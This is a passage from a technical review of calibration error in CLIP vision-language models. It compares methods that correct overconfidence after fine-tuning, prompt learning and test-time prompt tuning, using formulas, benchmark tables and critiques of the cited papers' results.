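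ECE values from different papers are hard to compare here. Zero-shot CLIP has an accuracy of 66.72% on ImageNet and an ECE of 5.99 points in another experiment in *General Response*, but 66.73% and 1.86 points in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration*. The accuracies suggest almost identical predictions, so the researchers probably computed the confidences or the ECE differently. The increases in ECE within each paper are more reliable than the absolute values.

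Two versions of a larger study report opposite effects of fine-tuning on calibration. In *A Closer Look*, Tu and colleagues write that CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet tend to have higher accuracy and "lower calibration error". The extended version, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, reports higher accuracy but "increased calibration error across all test sets". The second wording is probably the intended one, because both versions describe a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, which makes sense only if calibration got worse. Both also note exceptions, in which fine-tuned models are better calibrated than their zero-shot counterparts.

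The extended study includes 44 fine-tuned models instead of 32, but it doesn't present its new wording as a change in the findings. Results from Oh and colleagues also support an increase in calibration error under shift. However, "all test sets" may be too broad, because standard fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 lowered ECE from 5.70 to 4.63 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation* also compares tuning methods. It found that FLYP increased calibration error, and that LP-FT increased it slightly but recovered after temperature scaling. The table above shows the same recovery, but a large increase before scaling. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation* also reports that CoOp stayed well calibrated. The study tuned and tested on the same ImageNet classes, so this result is consistent with CoOp's ECE of 14.58 points on new classes.

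It is less clear why full fine-tuning causes overconfidence under shift. The explanation based on text embeddings doesn't carry over directly because it assumes fixed image vectors. Oh and colleagues prove, for a two-class problem, that the calibration error on shifted data is at most the sum of four terms: the calibration error on familiar data, the ratio $d/\sigma_{\min}$, the smallest combined error that any one classifier could achieve on both kinds of data, and a term that shrinks as the sample grows. Here $d$ is the number of image features and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix, which is near zero when some features are almost redundant. They conclude that fine-tuning should keep the features diverse and the model calibrated on familiar images.

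The bound is too loose to show that redundant features cause the miscalibration. The proof rescales every feature to variance 1, so $\sigma_{\min}$ can't exceed 1 and the ratio is at least $d$, which is in the hundreds for CLIP. The error being bounded is a squared difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. The bound therefore holds for any classifier, however badly calibrated, and the evidence for diverse features has to come from experiments.

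## Methods that restore calibration after fine-tuning

Users who download a tuned classifier can only correct its outputs, because changing the training loss requires doing the tuning themselves. The two output corrections described first never change the predicted class, so they can't reduce accuracy. They also can't recover the accuracy lost on new classes during tuning, and this drop in accuracy accounts for most of CoOp's overconfidence on those classes.

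### A different temperature for each class

Wang and colleagues call their class-dependent temperature distance-aware calibration (DAC). It measures how far tuning has moved each new class away from the base classes:

1. Embed the class names with the original template. For each new class $c$, find the five nearest base classes and average the distances to them, which gives $D_0(c)$.
2. Do the same with the tuned prompt, which gives $D_1(c)$.
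3. Take $e^{-D}$ as the closeness of a class to the base classes, and divide its closeness after tuning by its closeness before. Call the ratio $\gamma(c)$.
4. Classify each image as usual, then multiply the scale by the ratio of the predicted class and compute the confidence again.

The ratio is

$$\gamma(c) = \frac{e^{-D_1(c)}}{e^{-D_0(c)}} = e^{D_0(c)-D_1(c)},$$

and base classes always get a ratio of 1, so their confidence stays as it was.

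A ratio of 0.8 means that tuning increased the average distance by about 0.22. Multiplying a scale of 100 by this ratio gives 80, equivalent to a temperature of 1.25. If the predicted class leads each of 20 other classes by 0.03, its confidence drops from 0.50 to 0.36.

DAC needs the original template, the tuned prompt and the names of the base classes, but no images of the new classes and no further training. Across 11 datasets, it lowered CoOp's average ECE on new classes from 13.84 to 7.00 points. For PromptSRC, a tuning method that keeps the tuned features close to the original ones, ECE fell only from 3.84 to 3.63. PromptSRC had less error to correct, and the ratios were probably close to 1.

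Wang and colleagues also tried fitting one temperature on labelled images of the new classes, though users rarely have such images. This lowered CoOp's ECE on those classes to 7.56 points but raised it on base classes from 2.95 to 13.05. DAC achieved a slightly lower ECE on the new classes without any labels and did not change calibration on the base classes.

DAC can lower confidence that is already too low, because it uses only the text embeddings and not whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. On the texture dataset DTD, CoOp's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 42 points among answers with about 90% confidence, and DAC reduced that gap to 11 points. But MaPLe, which tunes inputs to both encoders, was underconfident by 13 points among answers with about 30% confidence, and DAC increased that gap to 15 points. In *M-PFT*, Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026) found that DAC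 raised the ECE of MMRL, a newer tuning method, from 3.72 to 4.95 points on new classes.

DAC also helps less after full fine-tuning. It lowered FLYP's average ECE on new classes from 13.27 to 10.40 points. FLYP changes the image encoder too, and distances between text embeddings can't capture that change.

If a user's label list contains both base and new classes, the model can mistake an image of a new class for a base class. The ratio is then 1, so DAC leaves the model's confidence in the wrong answer unchanged. The tests don't detect this weakness because they score base and new classes separately.

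### A different temperature for each image

Murugesan and colleagues use the original model as a reference for each image. Their sample-adaptive logit scaling (SaLS) takes the tuned model's logits $l$ and the zero-shot model's logits $l^0$ for the same image, and stretches or shrinks the tuned logits until they cover the zero-shot range:

$$l'_k = \frac{R(l^0)}{R(l)}\,\bigl(l_k - \min_j l_j\bigr) + \min_j l^0_j,$$

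where $R$ is again the range of the logits. Because only the gaps between logits matter, SaLS amounts to a temperature of $R(l)/R(l^0)$ for that image.

Suppose a picture has zero-shot logits of 27 for "dog", 25 for "wolf" and 22 for "fox". If tuning changes them to 30, 25 and 20, the range doubles from 5 to 10, and confidence in "dog" rises from 88% to 99%. SaLS halves the gaps between the tuned logits to restore the original range of 5, giving logits of 27, 24.5 and 22 and a confidence of 92%.

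The user needs no labels or access to the training process, but must keep the original model and run it on every image. For prompt learning this adds little overhead, because the two models share an image vector and differ only in their text embeddings.

Murugesan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 16 images per ImageNet class and averaged ECE over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. With a ResNet-50 encoder, SaLS lowered CoOp's ECE from 10.97 to 7.82 points, close to the zero-shot model's 7.18. With ViT-B/16, it lowered CLIP-Adapter's ECE from 7.82 to 4.38.

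Narrowing the logit range can also worsen calibration. Aiming for half the zero-shot range raised CoOp's ECE with ResNet-50 from 7.82 to 24.44 points. SaLS works on these images because the zero-shot range is about right for them. That range will probably be too narrow where tuning has made the model much more accurate, as on base classes.

### Limiting the range during tuning

Murugesan and colleagues also built the zero-shot range into training, in two ways. ZS-Norm applies the SaLS formula to the logits before computing the cross-entropy. The other version, which they call Penalty, leaves the logits as they are but adds a cost for every logit outside the zero-shot range:

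$$\lambda \sum_i \sum_k \Bigl[\max\bigl(0,\, l_{ik} - \max_j l^0_{ij}\bigr) + \max\bigl(0,\, \min_j l^0_{ij} - l_{ik}\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $i$ runs over the training images and $\lambda$ is 10. In the example above, the zero-shot range runs from 22 to 27, so the tuned logits of 30 and 20 would add 3 and 2 to the sum.

The Penalty method improved calibration on shifted images for every adapter and prompt-learning method tested. The largest improvement, 22 points, was for an adapter method whose accuracy had collapsed to 25.9%, compared with 57.2% for the zero-shot model. Penalty raised that accuracy to 49.2%, so part of the calibration improvement came from preventing a failed tuning run.

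ZS-Norm is less reliable. It raised the ECE of CLIP-Adapter with ViT-B/16 from 7.82 to 12.53 points. Murugesan and colleagues suspect that it doesn't stop the range of the raw logits from drifting. The formula supports this, because doubling all the raw logits leaves the normalised logits, and therefore the training loss, unchanged.

Both versions, ZS-Norm and Penalty, worsen calibration on base classes. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad et al., 2026) tested them on 11 datasets as baselines for its own method. ZS-Norm raised CoOp's average base-class ECE from 6.35 to 13.48 points, and Penalty raised it to 9.27. Underconfidence is the likely cause, as with KgCoOp. Penalty can also prevent the model from learning. On the base classes of the satellite dataset EuroSAT, accuracy was 47% with Penalty and 90% without it.

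### Holding other words in place

Dynamic outlier regularization (DOR) tries to avoid this by restraining only words outside the base classes. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* introduced it as an addition to existing tuning methods:

1. Take the nouns in WordNet, a database of more than 150,000 English words, and remove the base classes.
2. Rank the remaining nouns by their average similarity to the base classes, using the original text encoder, and keep the most similar.
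3. At each training step, draw a random batch of $B$ nouns from this pool.
4. Penalise the tuned prompt for moving their embeddings away from where the original template put them.

The penalty for a batch of nouns $o_1, \dots, o_B$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOR}} = 1-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\cos\bigl(\psi(t'_{o_b}),\psi(t_{o_b})\bigr),$$

where $\psi$ is the text encoder, $t'$ the tuned prompt and $t$ the original one. Training minimises the cross-entropy plus a multiple of this penalty. Because all words share the same learned vectors, holding the nouns in place also restrains the new classes, while the base classes can still move apart.

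With DOR, CoOp's average ECE fell from 14.58 to 6.49 on new classes and from 3.07 to 2.67 on base classes. Its accuracy on new classes rose from 61.74% to 72.01%, a larger change in points than the drop in ECE, so its average confidence may not have fallen. DOR may have improved calibration mainly by preserving accuracy, which DAC can't do.

The DOR paper says the method breaks the trade-off between base and new classes. The CoOp results support this, but with CoCoOp, a version of CoOp that adjusts the prompt to each image, DOR lowered ECE from 6.14 to 4.02 points on new classes and raised it from 3.60 to 4.22 on base classes. With DEPT, it lowered ECE from 14.58 to 7.50 on new classes and raised it from 6.04 to 7.67 on base classes.

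The choice of nouns makes little difference. In a separate comparison, the most similar nouns gave an ECE of 7.09 points on new classes, random nouns 7.33 and the least similar nouns 7.72. The pool can contain some of the new classes by chance, but removing them raised ECE only from 6.49 to 6.77. Using the new classes themselves gave 4.34, so it helps to include their names when they are known in advance.

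DOR also helps when the images change but the classes stay the same, although it wasn't designed for this. The table shows its effect on CoOp after tuning on ImageNet.

| Test set | ECE, zero-shot (points) | ECE, CoOp | ECE, CoOp with DOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.86 | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.44 | 4.19 | 1.95 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.88 | 8.40 | 4.97 |
| ImageNet-A | 8.34 | 15.34 | 11.07 |
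| ImageNet-R | 3.51 | 0.80 | 1.58 |
| Average of the four shifted sets | 4.79 | 7.18 | 4.89 |

DOR removed almost all of the calibration error that CoOp had added on new photographs and sketches, but only about 60% of it on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-R, where CoOp had improved calibration, DOR undid part of that improvement. For MaPLe, DOR reduced the average calibration error on the shifted sets from 5.23 to 4.58 points.

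Methods that tune the image side need images instead of nouns. The experiments used photographs from the half of ImageNet's classes that differed most from the classes used for tuning. Across four datasets, this lowered the average ECE on new classes from 6.99 to 5.58 points for visual prompt tuning and from 6.71 to 5.14 for CLIP-Adapter.

### Widening margins while keeping the embeddings' overall shape

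Sharifdeen and colleagues combine two penalties. The margin $m_i$ of a training image is the logit of its true class minus the highest logit among the other classes. The first penalty rewards a large average margin and discourages variation between images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\alpha\,\text{mean}(m_i) + \beta\,\text{Var}(m_i).$$

The reward for large margins should counter underconfidence on base classes, while the variance term should prevent occasional spikes in confidence. But a wide margin is harmful when the top class is wrong, so the second penalty keeps the text embeddings similar to the original ones as a group:

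$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{moment}} = \lVert \mu'-\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert \Sigma'-\Sigma\rVert_F^2.$$

Here $\mu'$ and $\Sigma'$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the tuned class embeddings, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are those of the original embeddings, and the second term is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. This restriction is looser than KgCoOp's because individual classes can move as long as the centre and spread of the group stay the same.

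| Tuning method | ECE on base classes, before → after (points) | ECE on new classes, before → after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 6.35 → 2.93 | 12.45 → 4.79 |
| MaPLe | 3.19 → 2.78 | 5.76 → 4.23 |
| KgCoOp | 6.02 → 5.47 | 3.71 → 3.33 |

More than half of CoOp's improvement on base classes comes from one dataset, Aircraft, where ECE fell from 25.70 to 4.96 points. On car models, ECE rose from 3.73 to 7.10. Ordinary temperature scaling did about as well on base classes, with an average ECE of 2.96, but left ECE on new classes at 9.45. The evidence for the two penalties therefore comes mainly from new classes.

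The test in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* wasn't entirely blind. The paper's supplement compares settings for the penalties by their results on both base and new classes of Caltech101, Food101 and DTD, which are all among the 11 test datasets. The settings matter, since raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased ECE on the new classes of those three datasets from 5.66 to 9.50 points.

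The improvement on shifted images was small. For MaPLe, average ECE on the four shifted ImageNet sets fell from 3.19 to 2.82 points for base classes and from 3.14 to 2.75 for new ones. Accuracies for base and new classes differ by less than 0.1 points on every set, which is very unlikely for two different halves of ImageNet, so it's safer to count the two reductions as one result. ZS-Norm and Penalty made calibration worse in this test, with average ECE above 5 points, although they had helped in Murugesan and colleagues' tests.

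The supplement also covers two models trained on pathology images. Across three collections of tissue images, the two new penalties lowered average ECE from 11.12 to 7.09 points. Murugesan and colleagues' Penalty reached 7.11, but its average accuracy was 4 points lower.

*M-PFT*, which shares an author with this work, replaces both penalties with ones based on angles. One pushes each class embedding away from its nearest neighbour, and the other pulls it towards its original position:

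$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{k\neq j}\cos(\phi_j,\phi_k) + \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\theta_j^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, $\phi_j$ is the tuned embedding of class $j$ and $\theta_j$ is the angle between it and the original embedding.

Ahamed and colleagues compared *M-PFT* with the older margin and moment penalties on ten datasets, using nine methods of tuning CLIP. Average ECE on new classes was 5.98 points without correction, 4.21 with the margin and moment penalties, and 3.86 with *M-PFT*. Almost all of the difference between the two approaches comes from one tuning method, MMRL, where the margin and moment penalties raised ECE from 3.72 to 6.10. Without MMRL, the averages are 3.97 and 3.91. The difference is clearer on SigLIP, where *M-PFT* lowered the average from 4.31 to 3.69, while the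 margin and moment penalties left it at 4.30.

In both methods, the term that preserves the original embeddings accounts for most of the improvement in calibration on new classes. With MaPLe, Ahamed and colleagues found that pushing classes apart raised ECE from 6.18 to 6.80 points when used alone, while pulling embeddings towards their original positions lowered it to 4.28 and using both lowered it to 4.08. Sharifdeen and colleagues report an average ECE of 5.09 for their margin penalty alone, but their figures for the ten individual datasets average 6.15, the same as MaPLe without any penalty.

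The theory behind *M-PFT* is weaker than its results. Ahamed and colleagues argue that tuning pushes the class embeddings together, which caps confidence on base classes, but *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration* found that CoOp spreads them apart. The cap is also very loose, as is the similar limit for hand-written templates. The method may work simply because it lets base classes separate while limiting how far each one moves.

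### A loss for full fine-tuning

Oh and colleagues train the whole model with FLYP's contrastive objective plus two terms that follow from their bound. The first term discourages redundant image features. The second trains the model to match the predictions of a copy whose weights are a running average of its own, which should keep its confidence from becoming extreme. They report that this gives better accuracy and calibration on shifted images than ordinary fine-tuning. The method requires full access to training, so it can't repair a model that someone else has already tuned.

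### Which results are comparable

Different studies start from different versions of CoOp. CoOp's average ECE on base classes is 3.07 points in the DOR study and 6.35 in Sharifdeen and colleagues' study, so a larger improvement in the second study does not necessarily mean a better method. Sharifdeen and colleagues also list DAC as a baseline for CoOp, but their DAC figures are identical to those Wang and colleagues published for a different CoOp run.

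DAC and DOR are easier to compare because both studies used CLIP ViT-B/16, 16 images per class, the same 11 datasets and three runs, and their uncorrected models had similar errors. The table gives average ECE on new classes in percentage points.

| Tuning method | DAC study, before → after | DOR study, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 13.84 → 7.00 | 14.58 → 6.49 |
| CoCoOp | 6.29 → 4.82 | 6.14 → 4.02 |
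| MaPLe | 5.77 → 4.61 | 5.46 → 4.44 |
| KgCoOp | 4.36 → 4.32 | 4.48 → 3.99 |
| PromptSRC | 3.84 → 3.63 | 4.15 → 3.80 |

Dynamic Outlier Regularization (DOR) reduced expected calibration error slightly more than Distance-Aware Calibration (DAC), except with PromptSRC, but it requires retraining. DAC can be applied to a model that is already tuned, and it achieves most of the same reduction when the initial error is large.

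The DOR study and Murugesan and colleagues' study also match closely on the shifted ImageNet sets. Both tuned CoOp with ViT-B/16 on 16 images per class, and their zero-shot results are nearly identical. The table shows averages over the four sets.

| Study | Method | Needs access to training | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murugesan and colleagues | Zero-shot | – | 57.15 | 4.78 |
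| | CoOp | – | 58.41 | 6.61 |
| | CoOp with ZS-Norm | Yes | 58.75 | 4.35 |
| | CoOp with Penalty | Yes | 59.18 | 4.91 |
| | CoOp with SaLS | No | 58.41 | 4.90 |
| DOR study | Zero-shot | – | 57.19 | 4.79 |
| | CoOp | – | 57.72 | 7.18 |
| | CoOp with DOR | Yes | 59.73 | 4.89 |

All four corrections bring ECE back to about the zero-shot level, and SaLS does so without retraining. Anyone who still has the original model therefore gains little calibration on these images by tuning again, although DOR and Penalty also raise accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

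## Calibration when the model adapts at test time

Fine-tuning and prompt learning need labelled images. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model or its outputs as the images to be classified arrive, using only those unlabelled images. This makes it attractive under distribution shift, where users often have many new images but no labels for them. It usually raises accuracy by a few points, but tends to make the model overconfident.

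### Test-time prompt tuning, step by step

Shu, Nie and colleagues introduced test-time prompt tuning (TPT) in 2022. Like CoOp, it replaces the words of the template with adjustable vectors, but it tunes them for one image at a time and without a label:

1. Start from a template such as "a photo of a".
2. Make many altered copies of the image, called views, for instance by cropping it at random.
3. Classify every view and keep the ones with the lowest entropy, where the model is most confident.
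4. Average the probabilities of the views that remain. Call the result $\tilde{p}$.
5. Change the prompt vectors by one gradient step that lowers the entropy of $\tilde{p}$.
6. Classify the original image with the new prompt, then reset the prompt for the next image.

The loss in step 5 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}} = H(\tilde{p}) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tilde{p}_k \log \tilde{p}_k.$$

The idea is that all views of a picture should get the same label, so a prompt that makes the confident views agree is probably better. Without the reset between images, errors accumulate. When Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let updates carry over from image to image in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%.

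### Why lower entropy means more confidence, right or wrong

To see what this loss rewards, suppose that a gradient step could change the logits $z_k$ directly. It would move each one in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = p_k\,(\log p_k + H).$$

An entropy-minimization step raises the logit of a class if its probability is above $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy, and lowers it if the probability is below. The most probable class is always above this threshold unless all the probabilities are equal. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the entropy is 0.90 and the threshold is 41%, so the step raises the first logit and lowers the other two. It does this even if the second class is correct, because the formula doesn't include the true class. TPT works through the prompt and on an average of views, so its effect on the original image is less direct, but its loss still rewards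 confidence regardless of correctness.

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*. Entropy minimisation lowered entropy by an average of 0.50 for images the model got right and 0.44 for images it got wrong. On the texture dataset DTD, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was 61%. They also found that the model predicted different classes from the views and the original image for 20.9% of images, so an update fitted to the views does not reliably control the confidence the user sees.

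Lowering the entropy of a model's prediction for an image doesn't necessarily make the predicted label more likely to be right. Entropy is an appealing target because it carries information about accuracy, and Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.93 between the two across batches of images. But this correlation only means that batches with low entropy tend to be easier.

Much of the accuracy gain may not depend on the entropy step. A method called ZERO takes a vote among the confident views without changing the prompt. In Huang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, it averaged 60.93% accuracy, compared with 59.91% for TPT and 57.20% for zero-shot CLIP. They did not measure calibration, so ZERO could still be overconfident.

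### Prototype and cache methods

Some methods adapt something other than the prompt. Test-time prototype shifting (TPS) learns a small shift for each class embedding, again by lowering entropy over confident views. TDA, which doesn't use gradients, caches features from earlier test images that the model classified with high confidence. It then measures how similar the new image is to these features and adds the resulting score to the zero-shot logits. It uses a second cache to lower the scores of classes that the model might confuse. Dual prototype evolving (DPE) maintains one set of class prototypes from text and another from images, and updates both as test images arrive.

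A cache can raise a model's confidence even if the adaptation method doesn't minimize entropy. If a new picture resembles earlier ones that the model labelled "wolf", the cache adds to the logit for "wolf", whether or not those labels were correct.

### How much calibration suffers

Jiang and colleagues tested these four methods and DLAE, which adjusts the logits, on CLIP ViT-B/16. The table shows average accuracy and ECE on the four shifted ImageNet sets. The last three columns cover only the ImageNet-A images whose predicted class stayed the same after adaptation.

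| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | Share of ImageNet-A with the same prediction (%) | Rise in confidence there (points) | Rise in ECE there (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 57.19 | 4.97 | – | – | – |
| TPT | 59.80 | 12.09 | 82.85 | 12.90 | 10.50 |
| TPS | 63.23 | 28.47 | 65.89 | 29.74 | 20.34 |
| TDA | 58.51 | 10.93 | 89.93 | 8.78 | 8.59 |
| DPE | 63.87 | 22.37 | 61.21 | 29.48 | 19.18 |
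| DLAE | 64.09 | 21.47 | – | – | – |

TPT gained 2.6 points of accuracy and more than doubled the ECE. TPS gained 6 points and raised the ECE almost sixfold.

The ImageNet-A columns isolate the effect of confidence. The model's predictions on those images didn't change, so its accuracy didn't either, but its confidence in them rose by 9 to 30 points. Jiang and colleagues call this prediction-preserving sharpening.

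Some of the extra confidence was justified. If the zero-shot model had been overconfident on these images at every confidence level, ECE would have risen by at least as much as confidence did. For TPS and DPE, ECE rose by 9 to 10 points less than confidence, so the zero-shot model must have been underconfident on some images. This makes sense because an answer that stays the same after a large change to the model is more likely to be right than one that changes.

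On ImageNet and ten other datasets, average ECE rose from 4.27 points to between 7.47 (TDA) and 24.29 (TPS). The worst case was TPS on EuroSAT's satellite images, where accuracy was 44.56% and ECE was 48.99 points. If all of that calibration error is overconfidence, the model was about 94% confident on average.

Across datasets and methods, ECE rose most where adaptation lowered entropy most. On ImageNet-A, confidence also tended to rise more than accuracy among images whose entropy fell, and the gap grew with the size of the fall. Images whose entropy stayed the same or rose showed no consistent pattern. According to Jiang and colleagues, *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of test-time adaptation for vision-language models, also found that many of the methods degrade CLIP's calibration.

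TPT could harm calibration more on artificially corrupted photographs. Huang and colleagues found that it left average accuracy on ImageNet-C almost unchanged, at 25.55% compared with 25.51% for zero-shot CLIP. If TPT raises confidence on those images as it does elsewhere, accuracy does not rise to match. Methods that adapt the normalisation layers of the image encoder were much more accurate there, reaching up to 34.98%, but the benchmark reports no calibration results for them either.

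### Adding a term that separates the classes

The first remedies keep TPT's entropy loss and add a second term. Yoon and colleagues had noticed that hand-written templates with more widely spread class embeddings tend to have lower ECE, so their method, C-TPT, rewards spread during tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C-TPT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}} - \lambda \times \text{dispersion}.$$

The dispersion is again the average distance of the class embeddings from their mean, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. On the four shifted sets, C-TPT lowered TPT's average ECE from 12.0 to 5.82 points with ViT-B/16 and kept nearly all of TPT's gain in accuracy. With ResNet-50, ECE fell only from 16.7 to 12.1, still well above the zero-shot model's 7.46. Yoon and colleagues also fitted a temperature to TPT's outputs on labelled ImageNet photographs. This lowered ECE too, but C-TPT had a lower average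 ECE without using any labels.

In *O-TPT*, Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues (2025) object that distance from the average is a poor measure of how well separated the classes are. Suppose there are four classes, each with an embedding of length one. If two classes share one point and the other two share the opposite point, the average is zero and each embedding is at distance 1 from it, the highest possible spread, but the model can't tell the classes in each pair apart. If the four embeddings are instead at right angles to one another, all four classes are separated, but the spread is only 0.87.

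O-TPT therefore penalises the angles between classes directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{O-TPT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}} + \lambda\,\lVert EE^{\top}-I\rVert^2 = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}} + \lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\cos^2(t_i,t_j),$$

where the rows of $E$ are the class embeddings $t_i$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. In the example, the penalty is $12\lambda$ for the paired classes and zero for those at right angles.

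To test the objection, Sharifdeen and colleagues split the images of a flower dataset by how similar the class embeddings were after ordinary TPT. In the half with more similar embeddings, ECE was 15.97 points with TPT, 6.04 with C-TPT and 4.75 with O-TPT. In the other half, ECE was 9.45, 4.27 and 3.80. O-TPT's advantage over C-TPT was larger in the half with more similar embeddings, as the argument predicts.

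On the shifted ImageNet sets, O-TPT's average ECE was 4.88 points, slightly below zero-shot CLIP's 5.04. But its accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 59.9% for TPT and 57.2% for zero-shot CLIP, so it lost most of TPT's accuracy gain. On ImageNet-R it was less accurate than zero-shot CLIP, at 72.6% against 74.0%. Overall, zero-shot CLIP had nearly the same accuracy and calibration as O-TPT without any adaptation.

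Two newer methods refine the same idea. A-TPT, by Ahamed and colleagues, maximises the diversity of the angles between class embeddings. SoC (semantic orthogonal calibration), by Fillioux and colleagues, separates the embeddings while preserving their semantic structure. O-TPT penalises similarity even between related classes such as "husky" and "malamute", although a blurry picture of one should leave the model unsure between the two.

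The strength of these terms, $\lambda$, is hard to choose without labels, because a user can't check which value suits a new kind of image. Yoon and colleagues set it to 50 on most datasets and to 20 on the shifted ImageNet sets, while Sharifdeen and colleagues used 18 and 2. Results also vary between implementations. When Huang and colleagues reran C-TPT, it averaged 55.62% accuracy on the shifted sets, below the zero-shot model and 4 points below Yoon and colleagues' figure. The reason is unclear, though a different $\lambda$ could be responsible.

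### Replacing the entropy loss

Choi and colleagues argue that these methods treat the side effects of entropy minimisation and leave the cause in place. Their replacement compares the prediction for the original image, $p$, with a target $p_{\text{aug}}$ averaged over the views:

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{aug}} \parallel p) = H(p_{\text{aug}},p) - H(p_{\text{aug}}).$$

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy, which pulls the original prediction towards the target. The second is the negative of the entropy that TPT minimises, so the loss no longer rewards a target simply for being sharper. The loss is zero when the two distributions are equal.

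Suppose one view gives "dog" 90% and "wolf" 10%, and another gives them 30% and 70%. The average for "dog" is 60%. TPT would push that average towards 100%, while the new loss pulls the confidence for the original image towards 60%.

Before averaging, Choi and colleagues also give each view its own temperature, which depends on the view's confidence $\alpha_i$:

$$T_i = T_{\max} - (T_{\max}-T_{\min})\,\alpha_i,$$

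with $T_{\max}=10$ and $T_{\min}=0.1$. A view with 95% confidence gets a temperature of about 0.6, which sharpens it, and one with 50% confidence gets about 5, which flattens it. The two change places at about 91%. Views on which the model is unsure therefore add little to the choice of class but make the target less certain.

The table gives Choi and colleagues' results for CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Method | Accuracy, four shifted sets (%) | ECE (points) | Accuracy, ten other datasets (%) | ECE (points) |
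|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 57.18 | 5.04 | 63.41 | 4.67 |
| TPT | 59.95 | 11.99 | 64.62 | 11.67 |
| C-TPT | 59.55 | 5.82 | 64.48 | 5.32 |
| O-TPT | 57.82 | 4.88 | 64.12 | 4.46 |
| New loss | 59.64 | 3.55 | 65.71 | 3.65 |

The new loss is the only method here that keeps most of TPT's accuracy gain and is clearly better calibrated than the zero-shot model on average. The improvement on shifted images comes mostly from ImageNet-A, where ECE fell from 8.61 to 5.37 points, and ImageNet-Sketch, where it fell from 4.95 to 1.30. The adapted model had a higher ECE than the zero-shot model on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet itself.

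The new loss improves calibration more than the temperatures do. When Choi and colleagues added each to a baseline separately, the temperatures lowered average ECE from 9.80 to 8.70 points and the new loss lowered it to 6.18. Using both lowered it to 3.65. The method can't detect an error that all the views share. If the model classifies every crop of a husky as a wolf, the target will be confident and wrong. On DTD, average confidence was 73% for right answers and 36% for wrong ones, or about 53% overall. Accuracy was 47%, so the remaining error is nearly all overconfidence.

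### Does spreading the classes help or harm?

C-TPT and O-TPT push class embeddings apart to reduce overconfidence. Research on few-shot tuning attributes CoOp's overconfidence on new classes to the same kind of movement. One experiment seems to support both accounts. On the same ten datasets, starting TPT from a prompt learned by CoOp instead of a hand-written template raised TPT's average ECE from 11.67 to 18.36 points, which fits the few-shot account. Adding C-TPT's reward for spread then lowered it to 10.04, and O-TPT's penalty lowered it to 7.91.

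The accounts conflict only if the spread of the class embeddings determines confidence. Spread sets at most a loose limit on confidence, as it does with hand-written templates. Two classes with embeddings at right angles get 50% each if the image is equally similar to both, and two classes with embeddings close together can still produce high confidence.

A model can therefore be overconfident even when its class embeddings are close together, and this seems to happen in TPT. Yoon and colleagues plotted the embeddings after tuning and found them clustered, like those of poorly calibrated prompt templates. TPT tunes the prompt for a single image, so it only has to separate the classes along the direction relevant to that image. CoOp tunes one prompt over many images of many classes, and lowers its loss by moving the classes apart more generally.

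It is less clear why rewarding spread should help TPT. It may simply weaken the entropy step. C-TPT and O-TPT change the prompt by a single step of AdamW, and AdamW's first step moves each coordinate by about the same amount however large the gradient is. A strong extra term therefore changes the step's direction without making it much longer, so less of the step goes toward lowering entropy. This explanation is conjecture, but it fits O-TPT's return to almost zero-shot accuracy and calibration.

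Choi and colleagues' results suggest that spread can also be a by-product of better tuning. On DTD, TPT had a spread of 0.32 and an ECE of 21.20 points, O-TPT had 0.47 and 7.88, and the new loss had 0.50 and 5.68. The new loss produced the widest spread even though it has no term that rewards spread. Testing whether spread itself improves calibration would require varying it while holding the fall in entropy fixed. Until that is done, spread is a useful warning sign within one method but a poor basis for comparing TPT with CoOp.

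### Restoring the original entropy

All of these remedies require a prompt to tune, so they can't correct TDA or DPE. Jiang and colleagues correct the outputs instead, whatever the method of adaptation. Their zero-shot-anchored entropy calibration (ZAEC) uses the unadapted model as a reference for each image:

1. Compute the entropy of the zero-shot prediction and of the adapted prediction.
2. If adaptation did not lower the entropy, leave the adapted prediction as it is.
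3. If it did, find the temperature above 1 that brings the entropy of the adapted prediction back up to the zero-shot value.

Entropy rises steadily with temperature, so there is only one such value, and a simple search finds it.

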